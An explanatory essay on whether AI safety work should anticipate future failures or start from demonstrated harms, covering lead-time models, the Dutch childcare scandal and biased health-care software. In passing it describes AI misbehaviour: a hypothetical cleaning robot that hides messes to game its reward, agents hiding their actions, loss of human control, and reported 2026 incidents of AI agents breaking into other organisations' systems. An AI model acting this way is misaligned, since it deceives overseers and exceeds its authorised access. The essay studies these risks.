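# Should AI safety anticipate future failures or start from demonstrated harms?

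## What is being disputed, and how the dispute began

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. People who work on AI's dangers disagree about where that study should begin. Some want research to look for failures before they happen, since a safeguard may take years to develop. Others think only demonstrated harms justify the money and attention, and a third group thinks the two kinds of work should not be separated. The dispute took its present form around 2015 and has gained more parties since.

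A chatbot could pass every safety test its developer runs and still give a stranger working instructions for making a poisonous gas about once in ten million queries. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while language models in use (the systems behind chatbots) receive billions of queries a day. If the test queries resemble ordinary use, a thousand of them have about a one in ten thousand chance of triggering the failure even once. At a billion queries a day, the chatbot would fail about a hundred times daily.

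This problem is present, because people are using the system today. It is also hypothetical, because nobody has recorded a victim.

### Three questions inside "near-term versus long-term"

People usually sort AI problems into near-term and long-term ones, which conflates three questions: when the harm would occur, whether anyone has demonstrated it, and how long research to counter it takes to produce results.

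Software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending is already doing demonstrated harm. In 2016, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined a widely used program. The New York Times (2016) reported that the program was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future offenders, and twice as likely to wrongly rate white defendants as low risk. Some work on this problem helps immediately, since a judge who knows about the bias can give the score less weight. Learning why complicated models produce their outputs would help with every such program, but that research takes years.

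A harm demonstrated today may do most of its damage later. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) ask whether the injustices current algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality.

Future harms do not always need slow research, either. A company that plans to let next year's assistant send email can foresee that it will sometimes send a private message to the wrong person, and a programmer can add a confirmation step in a week. Most people who say "long-term" are thinking of a system more capable than its makers that pursues goals they did not intend. That harm is in the future, nobody has recorded it, and the research may take decades.

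The chatbot fits neither label, because its harm could occur today but nobody has demonstrated it. Jones and colleagues hope that forecasts will let developers patch such failures before they appear in use. Patching could be quick, but a general guarantee about how often the failures occur would take much more work.

Prunkl and Whittlestone break the near/long-term distinction into four dimensions: how advanced the AI systems are, how far off their effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. They don't include how long research takes, though one of their own examples seems to depend on it. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against fear of superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher Etzioni was criticising, had never relied on its being imminent. Prunkl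 and Whittlestone conclude that Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed less about timing than about whether work on the risk today is important and tractable. Knowing when superhuman AI will arrive cannot settle that question unless one also knows how long the work would take.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) recalls that in 2020 the most respected forecast put the decisive breakthrough in AI about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had fallen below ten years, and he proposes that people stop using "long-term" as a name for the subject.

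### The vocabulary

A *demonstrated harm* is damage to people, property or institutions that someone has recorded and traced to an AI system in use. An *anticipated failure* is one that someone has described in advance, along with its mechanism, but that nobody has yet recorded in use. The chatbot's lapse is an anticipated failure. It is also a *rare failure*, one so infrequent per use that ordinary testing will probably not show it, though wide use may. A *long-term programme* is safety research that people choose because they expect failures in later or more widely used systems, and its results may take years. "Long-term" describes the research, not the failures, which may come soon.

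Several other terms come from industries that have dealt with accidents for longer. A *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm, whether or not it has yet, so the chatbot is a hazard from the day of its release. A *precursor*, or near miss, is an event that completes part of the path to an accident without causing one, as when the chatbot gives a user the instructions but the user never acts on them.

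*Probabilistic risk assessment* means estimating the chance of a severe accident by combining the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot writes the instructions once in ten million uses, that a filter misses one in ten of those outputs, and that one in a thousand recipients makes the gas. Multiplying the three gives one poisoning per hundred billion uses, or one every hundred days at a billion uses a day. This is valid only if each chance is estimated assuming that the earlier steps have gone wrong.

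A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer who has made a safety case for a chatbot as a homework tutor would need to make another before selling it to a chemical plant.

*Lead time* is how long it takes to develop a working safeguard. *Warning time* is the interval between the first demonstrated harm of a given kind and the first severe one. If lead time is four years and warning time is one, a safeguard started at the first demonstrated harm will be ready three years after the first severe one. The *evidence dilemma* is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

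### Two communities and their labels

Most researchers in the dispute belong to one of two communities. The *AI safety community* focuses mostly on failures of increasingly capable systems, up to the loss of human control over them. The *AI ethics community* focuses mostly on present injustice and harm. Häggström lists bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and energy use among its subjects. Outsiders do not always see the difference. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher who took a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI, admitted in November 2022 that a few months earlier he had thought the two names meant nearly the same thing.

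Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified papers and authors by the safety and ethics keywords they matched. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. Yet among authors with two or more papers, 27% were purely safety researchers, 22% were purely ethics researchers, and 51% had work matching both sets of keywords, so about half did not fit either label alone. The 51% figure probably overstates how many people work seriously in both fields, because one paper with a term from the other side makes an author "mixed".

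"Safety" has also changed meaning. In spring 2023, ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* noted that "AI safety" used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. A year later, Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", something everyone claims to support while meaning different things by it. The communities also do not correspond neatly to the two kinds of work. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, study rare failures that could occur in systems already in use, while the question about lasting inequality extends a typical AI ethics concern decades into the future.

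### From the 2015 letter to the factions of 2026

People worried about machines that could outthink them long before this dispute began. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the worry from the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" of self-improving machines, through the institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Until then the work was largely theoretical. The book drew publicity just as neural networks, the learning systems behind modern AI, were improving fast.

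In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, published an open letter calling for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. More than 150 people signed at first, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and well-known AI researchers. An attached twelve-page document set out research priorities under four headings: verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?). It covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs as well as superintelligence. This breadth was deliberate, because Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought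 that one-sided press coverage of the risks was hurting the field.

The agreement did not last long. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, wrote in a *New York Times* opinion piece, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, that warnings about superintelligence were a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She pointed to discrimination at work, at home and in the courts. In October Crawford and Calo (2016) made the same argument in *Nature*, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that month, Baum (2016) described two opposed camps and urged them to work together on both kinds of problem. He wanted AI researchers to value benefit to society above technology for its own sake, and he called for more technical work on safety and for government policy on AI.

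Another answer came from inside machine learning. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, set out to discuss accidents without superintelligence. They defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems, and they thought that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They explained five research problems through a robot that cleans an office:

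- It knocks over a vase because that way is faster (side effects).
- It covers up a mess because its reward depends on seeing none (reward hacking).
- It cannot ask people about every object it might throw away (scalable oversight).
- It experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration).
- It treats an office like the factory floor on which it learned to clean (distributional shift).

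Amodei and colleagues distinguished this programme from the more philosophical work of what they called the futurist community, and expected it to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They illustrated distributional shift with existing speech-recognition systems, which were usually overconfident when they mistranscribed noisy or accented speech. The paper connected long-term worries to ordinary engineering, but the robot was fictional and most of the failures described were still anticipated, so the paper did not answer Crawford's objection about priorities.

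After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the argument reached a far larger public. In the spring of 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI systems. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the risk of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

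Critics, including some at Human Rights Watch, quickly replied that scientists should focus on known risks instead of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, formerly co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected that the warning came from people who had put billions of dollars into the companies concerned. Häggström counts among the surge of complaints a *Nature* editorial whose headline called for people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said that bias and misinformation were also urgent and that societies can manage several risks at once.

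By September 2026 two camps no longer covered the field. That month the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in public, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (the first author of *Concrete Problems*) called for slower development, and companies were still disclosing incidents in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. NPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* sorted the participants into six groups:

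- accelerationists and the "tech right", who want fast development without regulation;
- a populist right worried about jobs, children and corporate power;
- "safetyists", who warn of catastrophe and call for regulation;
- effective altruists, who fund much of the work on catastrophic risk;
- the AI ethics camp;
- a group that regards AI as a normal technology and rejects both utopian and doomsday accounts of it.

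The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* grouped people by whether they wanted to slow AI development down or speed it up, with others in between or changing sides. It did not group them by when the harms they fear occur.

The older dispute continues within the new one. In September The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* argued that the agent incidents left no excuse for dismissing the danger. In October the same magazine ran *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, whose main example was software that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army had used to list people to kill in Gaza. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that claims of existential risk were overblown and amounted to "regulatory capture", in which companies bend regulation to their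 own advantage. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, but he speaks for a camp that wants AI development free of regulation. Gebru objects that the companies are lobbying to regulate themselves and so escape liability under existing law.

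## The case for a long-term programme of anticipation

The central argument for a long-term programme is that a safeguard may come too late if work on it starts only after an AI system has hurt someone. Supporters add that safety is easier to design in than to add afterwards, and that some harms can never be undone.

### Lead time and warning time

Suppose a safeguard takes L years to develop (the lead time) and the first severe harm comes W years after the first demonstrated one (the warning time). If work begins at the first demonstrated harm, it will finish before the first severe one only if W is at least L. Researchers who start H years earlier need H + W to be at least L.

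Suppose that a safeguard takes four years to develop. Nobody knows the warning time in advance, so suppose also that one, three and six years are equally likely. A team that waits for the first harm will be in time only if the warning lasts six years, a one-in-three chance. A team that starts a year before the first harm will also be in time if the warning lasts three years. A team that starts three years before the first harm will be in time in all three cases.

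More money does not always shorten L, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. To build a tool that detects when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) is hiding what it does, researchers first have to produce the behaviour in a laboratory, then design a detector and check it on newer systems. AI companies then have to build it into their products. If one of the four years is work that more people can share, and the other three are steps that cannot overlap or go faster, ten times as many people would cut the lead time only to 3.1 years. A team that waited for a warning and got it one year ahead would still be about two years late.

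Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, write that developers cannot solve the main technical problems of AI safety simply by using more computing power to train bigger models. Some of those problems may need breakthroughs, and nobody can plan when those will happen.

A government that could take systems out of service after the first harm would lengthen W, and so would need less of a head start. The condition also does not identify which failures to prepare for. If one anticipated failure in ten ever happens, society funds ten early programmes to get one safeguard that it uses. That may still be worth the money, depending on how bad the one failure would have been.

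### What to do early and what to leave until later

Someone can accept the argument from time without wanting all the work done at once. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered how the value of work depends on when it is done. An existential risk is one that could permanently destroy humanity's prospects, for example by killing everyone.

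One of Ord's considerations, which he calls *nearsightedness*, favours late work. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that regulation mattered more or that the AI industry would have done the same research anyway.

Four other considerations favour early work:

- *Course setting* means finding out whether a movement is heading the right way. A correction is worth more the sooner it comes.
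- *Self-improvement* means gaining skills, influence or better organisation. People who gain these early have longer to use them.
- *Growth* means using labour now to get more labour later. Ord thinks that an hour of recruiting early on could produce a hundred hours of work in the end.
- *Serial depth* is the problem of steps that must follow one another. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth.

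Ord concluded that research on particular risks might easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while work on growth or direction might be worth ten times as much in 2014 as later. He judged these figures plausible but had no data behind them. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and recruitment, and leaving most research on particular risks to later decades. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect or attracts people to it.

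So the essay supports a long-term programme, though one that starts with less technical research than its readers might expect. It also slightly weakens the argument from lead time. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most. If AI safeguards involve similar delays, two years' warning would be enough.

His advice also depended on when he gave it. In 2014, a survey of 174 experts had estimated a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, which left time to recruit first and do the research afterwards. The decade he set aside for recruitment ended in 2024, so by his own schedule the balance should have shifted towards research by now.

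### Cotton-Barratt's model

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that, other things being equal, people should prefer to work early and to work on risks that might come early. If human-level AI is fifty years away, many others will have time to work on its safety, but if it is ten years away, only the people working now can help. An extra year of research does more good in the second case, because it adds more to a small total than to a large one.

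Cotton-Barratt turned this into a model that compares two problems. In the "soon" problem, people first have to deal with roughly human-level AI within twenty years of 2015. In the "later" problem, they face it between twenty and seventy years after 2015. The model makes four assumptions:

1. The value v of a little extra work on a problem is the probability p of facing that problem, multiplied by the probability that the extra work solves it.
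2. Nobody knows how hard either problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand or so. The chance of success therefore rises with the logarithm of the total resources r that people devote to the problem before they need a solution. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and one extra unit of work helps in proportion to 1/r.
3. Work done now is less relevant than work done close to the time. The factor n measures how relevant it is, which brings in Ord's nearsightedness.
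4. Work done now does not change how much work other people do.

Dividing the value of work on one problem by the value of work on the other gives:

v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [n(soon) / n(later)] × [r(later) / r(soon)]

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the three ratios. Their median estimates were that the soon problem was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon problem, and that the later problem would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so on this model extra work on the soon problem is worth about three times as much as extra work on the later one, even though the soon problem is much less likely to arise.

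He doubted the fourth assumption, so he built a second model with the opposite one. Here work attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially. Someone who raises the amount of work done so far by 1% keeps the total 1% higher at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of the total, that 1% adds the same amount whenever the deadline falls, and the later problem loses the disadvantage of being crowded. With h for the work already done on each problem, the simplified formula is:

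v(soon) / v(later) = [p(soon) / p(later)] × [h(later) / h(soon)]

The median estimate of the second ratio was 3, which gives 0.66, so work on the later problem is now worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the earlier one.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models. He concluded that the two kinds of work have similar value, that work on the later problem is useful mainly for attracting more work, and that the models "weakly suggest" paying more attention to the soon problem. The weak wording is right, because the first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and 153 with the highest. He also warned that a different assumption about diminishing returns could change the result substantially.

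The estimates are now eleven years old. If the other medians still held, the second model would also favour the soon problem once that problem was more than a third as likely as the later one. Forecasts have moved a long way in that direction, but the other medians have probably changed too. Many more people work on AI safety than in 2015, which lowers the value of adding one more.

Cotton-Barratt also offered a reason why people might neglect an early danger. If someone sensibly gives it a 1% chance, then in most of the other 99 cases out of 100 it will look in hindsight as if it never had any chance, and few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look like a waste.

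The model has a more basic limit when applied to the dispute over demonstrated harms, because both of its problems are anticipated. It also treats them as equally bad, since each could end in an existential catastrophe. A demonstrated harm would score well on probability, which is already 1, and on relevance, since researchers can see what they are dealing with. Comparing it with an anticipated catastrophe would require adding a term for severity, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

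### Planning without a date

Ord returned to the question of timing in *Broad Timelines* in March 2026, this time writing about transformative AI. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date for it is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

Ord thinks everyone's estimate should be about this broad, because well-informed people disagree so much and many of them are very unsure. When Ord wrote, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and has a reputation for expecting powerful AI very soon, gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all intellectual work by 2028. His 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

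The first of Ord's two practical conclusions is that uncertainty does not excuse governments from preparing. They cannot wait for it to clear, since it probably won't until the events arrive. Nor can they plan only for whichever credible date they prefer. Ord compares that to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In an interview recorded that July, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he again warned against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

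The second conclusion is that slow work is often still worth doing. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. Even if its arrival would make the book worthless, the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. Ord's median arrival date is twelve years away, so a ten-year project would similarly keep more than half. He counts foundational research, training students and founding new fields as slow work of this kind. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time once they allow for AI arriving first.

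But Ord also argues that direct work done today gets a bonus, much as in Cotton-Barratt's first model, because AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later. He recommends a mixture. He thinks the world at large does too little to prepare for transformative AI arriving soon, and that people already working on the problem may do too little work that takes five years or more.

### Is safety cheaper to design in?

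Advocates of early work often say that engineers should build safety in from the start because adding it later costs far more. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to analysing extreme risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) give the early internet as an example. Many of its protocols, the rules computers use to exchange data, lacked security features, which still causes problems for users. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development.

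That estimate comes from F. R. Frola and C. O. Miller's 1984 report on aircraft acquisition for the US Department of Defense. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives a similar figure, that engineers make 70 to 90% of the design decisions that affect safety while settling the concept, requirements and architecture. Both figures are about when people make decisions, not how much more it costs to change them later.

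*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) repeats the claim that correcting a fault costs a hundred times more during development and a thousand times more during production or testing. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced the citations for this idea in software and found that nearly all led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or to related works. Boehm's figures came from large projects at four American companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards.

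Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. They found that fixing a problem in a later phase did not consistently or substantially take more effort than fixing it soon after it was introduced. All the projects used the same development method, which came from the employer of two of the four researchers, so the result might not hold for other projects. Earlier evidence is mixed. Engineers at Toshiba and IBM reported that on large projects a fault cost more than a hundred times as much to fix after delivery, but nobody else can check their data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical faults took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

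Nobody should therefore apply a multiplier of a hundred or a thousand to AI, but some early choices are still very hard to reverse. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that adding a safety feature late is sometimes infeasible, so developers have to release the system without it. The ordinary software bugs that Menzies and colleagues counted are a poor guide to those cases.

Even the weaker claim is about work early in the life of one system, not work done years before the system exists. A company can think about safety when it designs next year's model without funding any long-term research, but it cannot include a safeguard that nobody has invented. If the safeguard takes four years to invent and the company takes one year to design a model, somebody has to start the research three years before design begins.

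### Harms that cannot be undone

People usually make technology safer by learning from accidents. That works only if they survive the accident and can repair the damage. Bengio and colleagues fear an irreversible loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended and people can no longer intervene. If the first demonstrated harm of a kind is also the severe one, W is zero, and waiting for it fails however short the lead time is. Precursors might still give some warning if people recognise them.

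Hendrycks and Mazeika make the point using "nines of reliability". A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Most industries reach a point where the remaining risk is acceptable, but Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no such point exists for an existential risk, because even one permanent failure is intolerable. If catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, which they admit is a simplification, each extra nine makes civilisation last ten times longer on average. This argument implies that more reliability is always worth having, but it doesn't establish how much other work, including work on demonstrated harms, society should give up for it.

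Bengio and colleagues write that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They don't put a figure on either cost, but suppose that being unprepared for some disaster would cost a hundred times as much as preparing for it. If the preparation is certain to work, it is worth the money whenever the disaster is more than 1% likely. If the preparation has only a one in ten chance of working, the disaster has to be more than 10% likely. So even if the outcome would be terrible, the argument holds only if its probability isn't tiny and the research has a reasonable chance of success.

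The preparation they want is expensive. They ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, at a time when, by their estimate, only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety. Some of that money would go to present problems such as bias. For regulation, they suggest rules that take effect when AI systems reach certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Such rules impose little burden if the capabilities never appear, but research uses up money and researchers' years whether or not the danger comes.

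Early research can also do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that work meant to improve safety sometimes makes AI systems more capable as a side effect. For example, training a language model on users' preferences may make it better behaved, but it also tends to make the model smarter, because users prefer smarter models. If early safety research speeds up AI in this way, it brings the danger closer and loses some of the time it was supposed to gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on general capability as well as its effect on safety.

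### What early researchers cannot know

The main objection to a long-term programme is that nobody can make a system safe without knowing what it will be like. Ord's argument about nearsightedness is one form of this objection, and recent history supports it. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord notes that nine years earlier there were no large language models, and no transformers, the neural networks they are built on. A researcher who had spent the decade before that on safeguards for one particular design could have lost most of that work.

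Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that people often improve a future they cannot foresee in detail, as when they save for retirement without knowing what they will need the money for. Researchers can likewise find dead ends, create tests that others use, make safety features cheaper and have ideas ready for a crisis, when governments tend to use proposals that already exist. Their running example is anomaly detection, noticing when a system encounters a situation unlike those it learned from. This can happen to any AI system that learns from examples, so the problem will remain after present designs are replaced.

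This reply is good for some kinds of work and poor for others. How well a piece of work survives a change of architecture (the basic design of an AI system) depends on what it needs from the system:

| Kind of work | What it needs from the AI system | After a change of architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Trained researchers, money, institutions | Nothing | Survives, though people must learn the new design |
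| Rules that a capability triggers | A way to measure the capability | Survives, with new measurements |
| Descriptions of general problems, such as a system gaming its reward | That it learns by pursuing a measurable goal | Survives wherever that remains true |
| Tests of behaviour | That people can give it tasks and see the results | The method survives, but many of the test questions need replacing |
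| Tools for reading a system's inner workings | Knowledge of its particular parts | The general ideas may survive, but the tools mostly do not |
| Repairs to one model's known faults | That model | Does not survive |

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that covers up messes, which illustrates the third row. The robot would have the same incentive to cover them up whatever kind of network controlled it. But a method that stopped the behaviour by adjusting particular connections inside one network would be useless in a robot with a different network.

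The objection therefore applies most strongly to the detailed technical research that Ord wanted to postpone in 2014. It applies less to the work at the top of the table, but that work prevents nothing until someone turns it into a safeguard for a real system. This last stage also takes time, and part of it cannot begin until researchers know what the system looks like.

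## The case for putting demonstrated harms first

One practical reason to begin with demonstrated harms is that researchers know what a system already in use looks like and can find the people it has hurt. Most people who want to begin there have deeper reasons, which critics often treat as a single argument. Many in the AI ethics community argue from justice that companies owe something to the people their systems are hurting now. Some investors and engineers argue from evidence, doubting that anyone can design or judge a safeguard against a failure nobody has seen. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want society to prepare for some disasters in advance, provided someone can trace a well-supported path to them. These arguments don't depend on one another, and they imply different spending priorities.

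### The argument from justice

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, replied within days to the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. DAIR (2023) objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, including exploited workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. It wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering AI output.

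DAIR also objected that discussing an AI product as a powerful mind with its own aims obscures the company's responsibility for it. The company chooses the training data, releases the product and takes the revenue, but this way of talking makes it look like a bystander. DAIR wrote that accountability belongs to the builders of these systems, not to the artifacts. It asked for laws that require companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for their products' outputs.

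Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, makes the case on moral grounds. In *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says AI already threatens or harms low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also reaches the most privileged person in the world implies that the others don't matter until then. Margaret Mitchell, whose research the pause letter cited, makes a similar point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also complains that the letter served the priorities of its organisers' supporters.

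Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, says that concentrating on future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon". She wants action on biased outputs and leaks of private information. She also says, as Kate Crawford did in 2016, that talk of future systems distracts people from present harms, a factual claim that needs its own evidence.

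Other critics in this camp share Gebru's suspicion that the warnings serve the companies. Dylan Baker, a DAIR engineer, called the 2023 extinction statement "self-serving hype" in the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. Gebru told Democracy Now! that company leaders market their products as superintelligent when they should be discussing faulty and unreliable systems. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, written after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, also blames the press for assuming that the people who build the technology must know best what it will do.

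The charge of self-interest is the weakest part of the case. It fits some of the people who give warnings but not others, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. The argument about justice doesn't depend on the charge, because someone who lost her benefits because of a faulty system has a claim against its owner, whatever people's motives for discussing superintelligence.

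### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration pays working parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare in advance and recovers any overpayment later. From 2013 it used a risk model to score applications, and officials checked the ones with high scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the model learned from past cases and that the officials received no explanation for a high score.

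The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that the model treated whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator of risk. The authority found this unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in May 2018 the tax administration still held dual-nationality records it did not need on about 1.4 million people. In 2021 the authority fined the administration €2.75 million.

Most of the damage came from what happened after a check. For years the administration applied an all-or-nothing rule: parents who could not prove that they had paid a small part of the childcare bill had to return the whole year's benefit. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which found that the treatment of these parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers,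 officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the next month. Estimates then put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. Each was to receive at least €30,000, for a minimum total of about €780 million. Later counts of wronged parents were higher.

This harm was real, but it is less clear how much of it the model caused. Software helped choose whom to check, but the ruin came from a repayment rule that people made and courts upheld until 2019. The scandal therefore strongly supports DAIR's view that institutions should answer for how they use such systems. It gives weaker support to technical research on bias, which could have removed the discrimination but would have left the rule in place, with the same ruin spread more evenly across nationalities.

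### The American health-care algorithm

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to identify candidates for programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients.

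The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. It did not use race as an input. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, about $1,801 a year less in this sample, partly because Black patients have more trouble getting treatment. The software therefore underestimated how much help Black patients needed, even though it predicted costs accurately.

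The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. If the hospital had selected patients by health instead, the share who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they then developed a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. It reduced the bias by 84%, as measured by how many more chronic conditions Black patients had than white patients with the same score.

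The study measured who got places in the programme, but not the illnesses or deaths that those places might have prevented, so the full extent of the harm is unknown. The bias remained hidden until outsiders obtained the hospital's records and compared scores with actual illness. A policy of starting from demonstrated harms therefore has to pay people to look for undiscovered harms, or it will favour harms whose victims already have help from lawyers and journalists.

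### Gebru's objection to general-purpose models

In AI Now Institute's *Frugal AI*, an interview for the 2026 India AI Impact Summit, Gebru goes further than asking companies to repair their existing systems. She argues that a model meant to do everything can never be safe, because nobody can say what its correct output is. Whisper, OpenAI's general speech model, invents whole passages. Older speech-recognition software also made mistakes, but it had a defined task and did not do this. Gebru says doctors use Whisper to write patient notes, and that it once turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into one about a man with a "terror knife" who had killed people.

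Gebru prefers many small tools, each built for one purpose by people who know the setting. Her examples include Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, which collects data to revive the Māori language, and similar organisations for Ethiopian and Ghanaian languages. She wants these organisations to share data and offer customers a single point of access. DAIR is building its own computing cluster for such work. Gebru estimates that the cluster will have a one-time cost of $400,000, while the equivalent service from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year.

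Even Gebru, a strong critic of speculation about AI, reasons about failures before they hurt anyone. Her claim that general models will never be safe is a prediction, and an invented sentence in a medical record is only a hazard until a doctor acts on it. But she reasons from something people can already observe, that general models have no defined task.

### The argument from evidence

The 84% improvement in the health-care software illustrates the argument from evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias, change what the software predicted, and measure the bias again. Researchers working on a failure that nobody has seen have no initial measurement to compare later results with.

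It is hard to test a fix for a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot gives out instructions for a poisonous gas once in ten million queries, and someone builds a filter meant to halve that rate. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need to see about fifty failures without the filter and twenty-five with it to be fairly sure that it works, which would take half a billion queries in each group. At a billion queries a day, ordinary use would supply the unfiltered group in twelve hours, but in that time the chatbot would give out the instructions about fifty times.

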